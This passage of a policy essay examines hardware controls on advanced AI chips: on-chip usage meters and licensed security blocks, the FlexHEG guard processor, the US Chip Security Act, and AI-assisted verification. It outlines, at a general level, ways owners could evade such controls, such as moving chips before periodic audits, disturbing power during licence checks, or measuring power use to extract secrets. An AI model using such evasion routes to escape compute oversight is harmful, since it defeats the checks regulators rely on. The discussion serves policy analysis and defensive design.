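Reliable usage records are further from being ready. Nvidia's H100 already counts its calculations, but engineers built the counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari considers them suitable where cloud companies cooperate but weak against anyone else. A stronger proposal would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block would shut off an essential circuit unless a regulator had signed a new licence. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million of the H100's 80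 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

Another design, FlexHEG, puts a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure that erases its secrets if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing AI chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

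On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Neither chamber had held a final vote by 5 December, but the bill will probably become law because Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century.

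The Act is less demanding than the proposals for built-in meters. The committee's version lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits and signal-based location checks, and requires only one. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. Chipmakers could therefore comply through software or audits without changing their circuits.

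In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits give owners time to move chips before the auditors arrive, and wants inspections at random or on short notice. The objection seems right, though a periodic audit would still catch chips that an owner has already sold and can't get back in time.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its 30 November announcement makes the association's position hard to defend, at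 least for location checks.

### How much time could AI-assisted design save?

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that chips containing it would need another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If AI halved the development time, the total would fall to between four years nine months and six years. Better design tools have little effect on the remaining four years, which depend on how fast data centres replace old chips.

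AI tools suit the work of developing a security block, which is small and has a precise purpose. A formal verification tool can try to prove a rule such as "the protected circuit never runs when the allowance is zero". A design agent could write the block, draft the rules and fix any failures. The circuit that checks a licence's signature would be harder to verify, because automatic tools often fail to complete proofs about complicated arithmetic.

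Early checking matters more here than in most circuits, because a flaw in finished silicon may be impossible to repair. Attackers repeatedly targeted Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors, after its release, sometimes by exploiting tiny changes in voltage. A large quantum computer could also break the signature method in the security-block proposal. Since the design fixes the regulator's public keys in permanent memory, replacing the method would mean replacing the chip.

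A proof about the RTL code doesn't cover physical attacks. An owner can disturb the power supply at the moment the chip checks a licence, or measure the chip's power use to work out a secret. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against such attacks. However, blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5% of an H100, so lack of space is unlikely to stop the idea. Testing whether the defences work is a larger difficulty, because it takes finished chips, laboratory equipment and people skilled at attacking hardware. AI tools can also help attackers look for weaknesses.

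Not every purpose requires perfect protection against tampering. Ansari distinguishes companies avoiding a licence fee from governments with specialised laboratories, and argues that even a government couldn't alter thousands of chips one at a time. A better aim is to make tampering expensive and ensure that it leaves marks inspectors can find. The more serious danger from a government is a hidden change made during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run. AI could help detect such changes by comparing images of finished dies with the layout the designer approved.

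### Why more designers make adoption harder

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI accelerators, so a feature that its engineers add reaches most new chips. If 30 firms design them, each has to include the feature and connect it correctly. If every firm has a 95% chance of getting it right, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them do is:

$$P = 0.95^{\,n}$$

If each designer independently has a 95% chance of making monitoring work on its chips, the chance that it works for all of them is 77% with five designers and 21% with 30. A buyer who wants to avoid monitoring needs only one chip on which it doesn't work. Some designers might also see an advantage in leaving it out. A regulator would have to test every new version of every chip, and AI that makes redesign cheap would mean more versions to test.

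If all designers used the same security block, AI and human reviewers could concentrate on checking one circuit thoroughly. The FlexHEG proposal recommends building on open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which anyone can inspect. Foundries could then refuse advanced AI designs that lack the shared block, and looking for a known block in a layout is much easier than estimating what an unfamiliar chip can do. The foundry would still have to confirm that the block controls something essential, because a designer could include it but let the rest of the chip run without it. Confirming this requires the designer's netlist or RTL, which raises the problem of confidential files again. An undiscovered flaw in the shared block would also affect every chip that uses it.

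Foundry enforcement would not cover chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes, unless China agreed to the same requirement. Ansari points out that China and other importing countries are likely to see a remote off-switch as American control over their infrastructure. Some proposals would share control among several governments, which might make the switch easier to accept, but nobody has worked out in detail how they would operate.

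Ansari also warns that developing and spreading these features may take about as long as a few manufacturers remain dominant. Barnett writes that if governments couldn't trust the monitoring, they would have to fall back on full access to the work running on each chip or, as a last resort, on switching the chips off while inspectors from rival countries watch.
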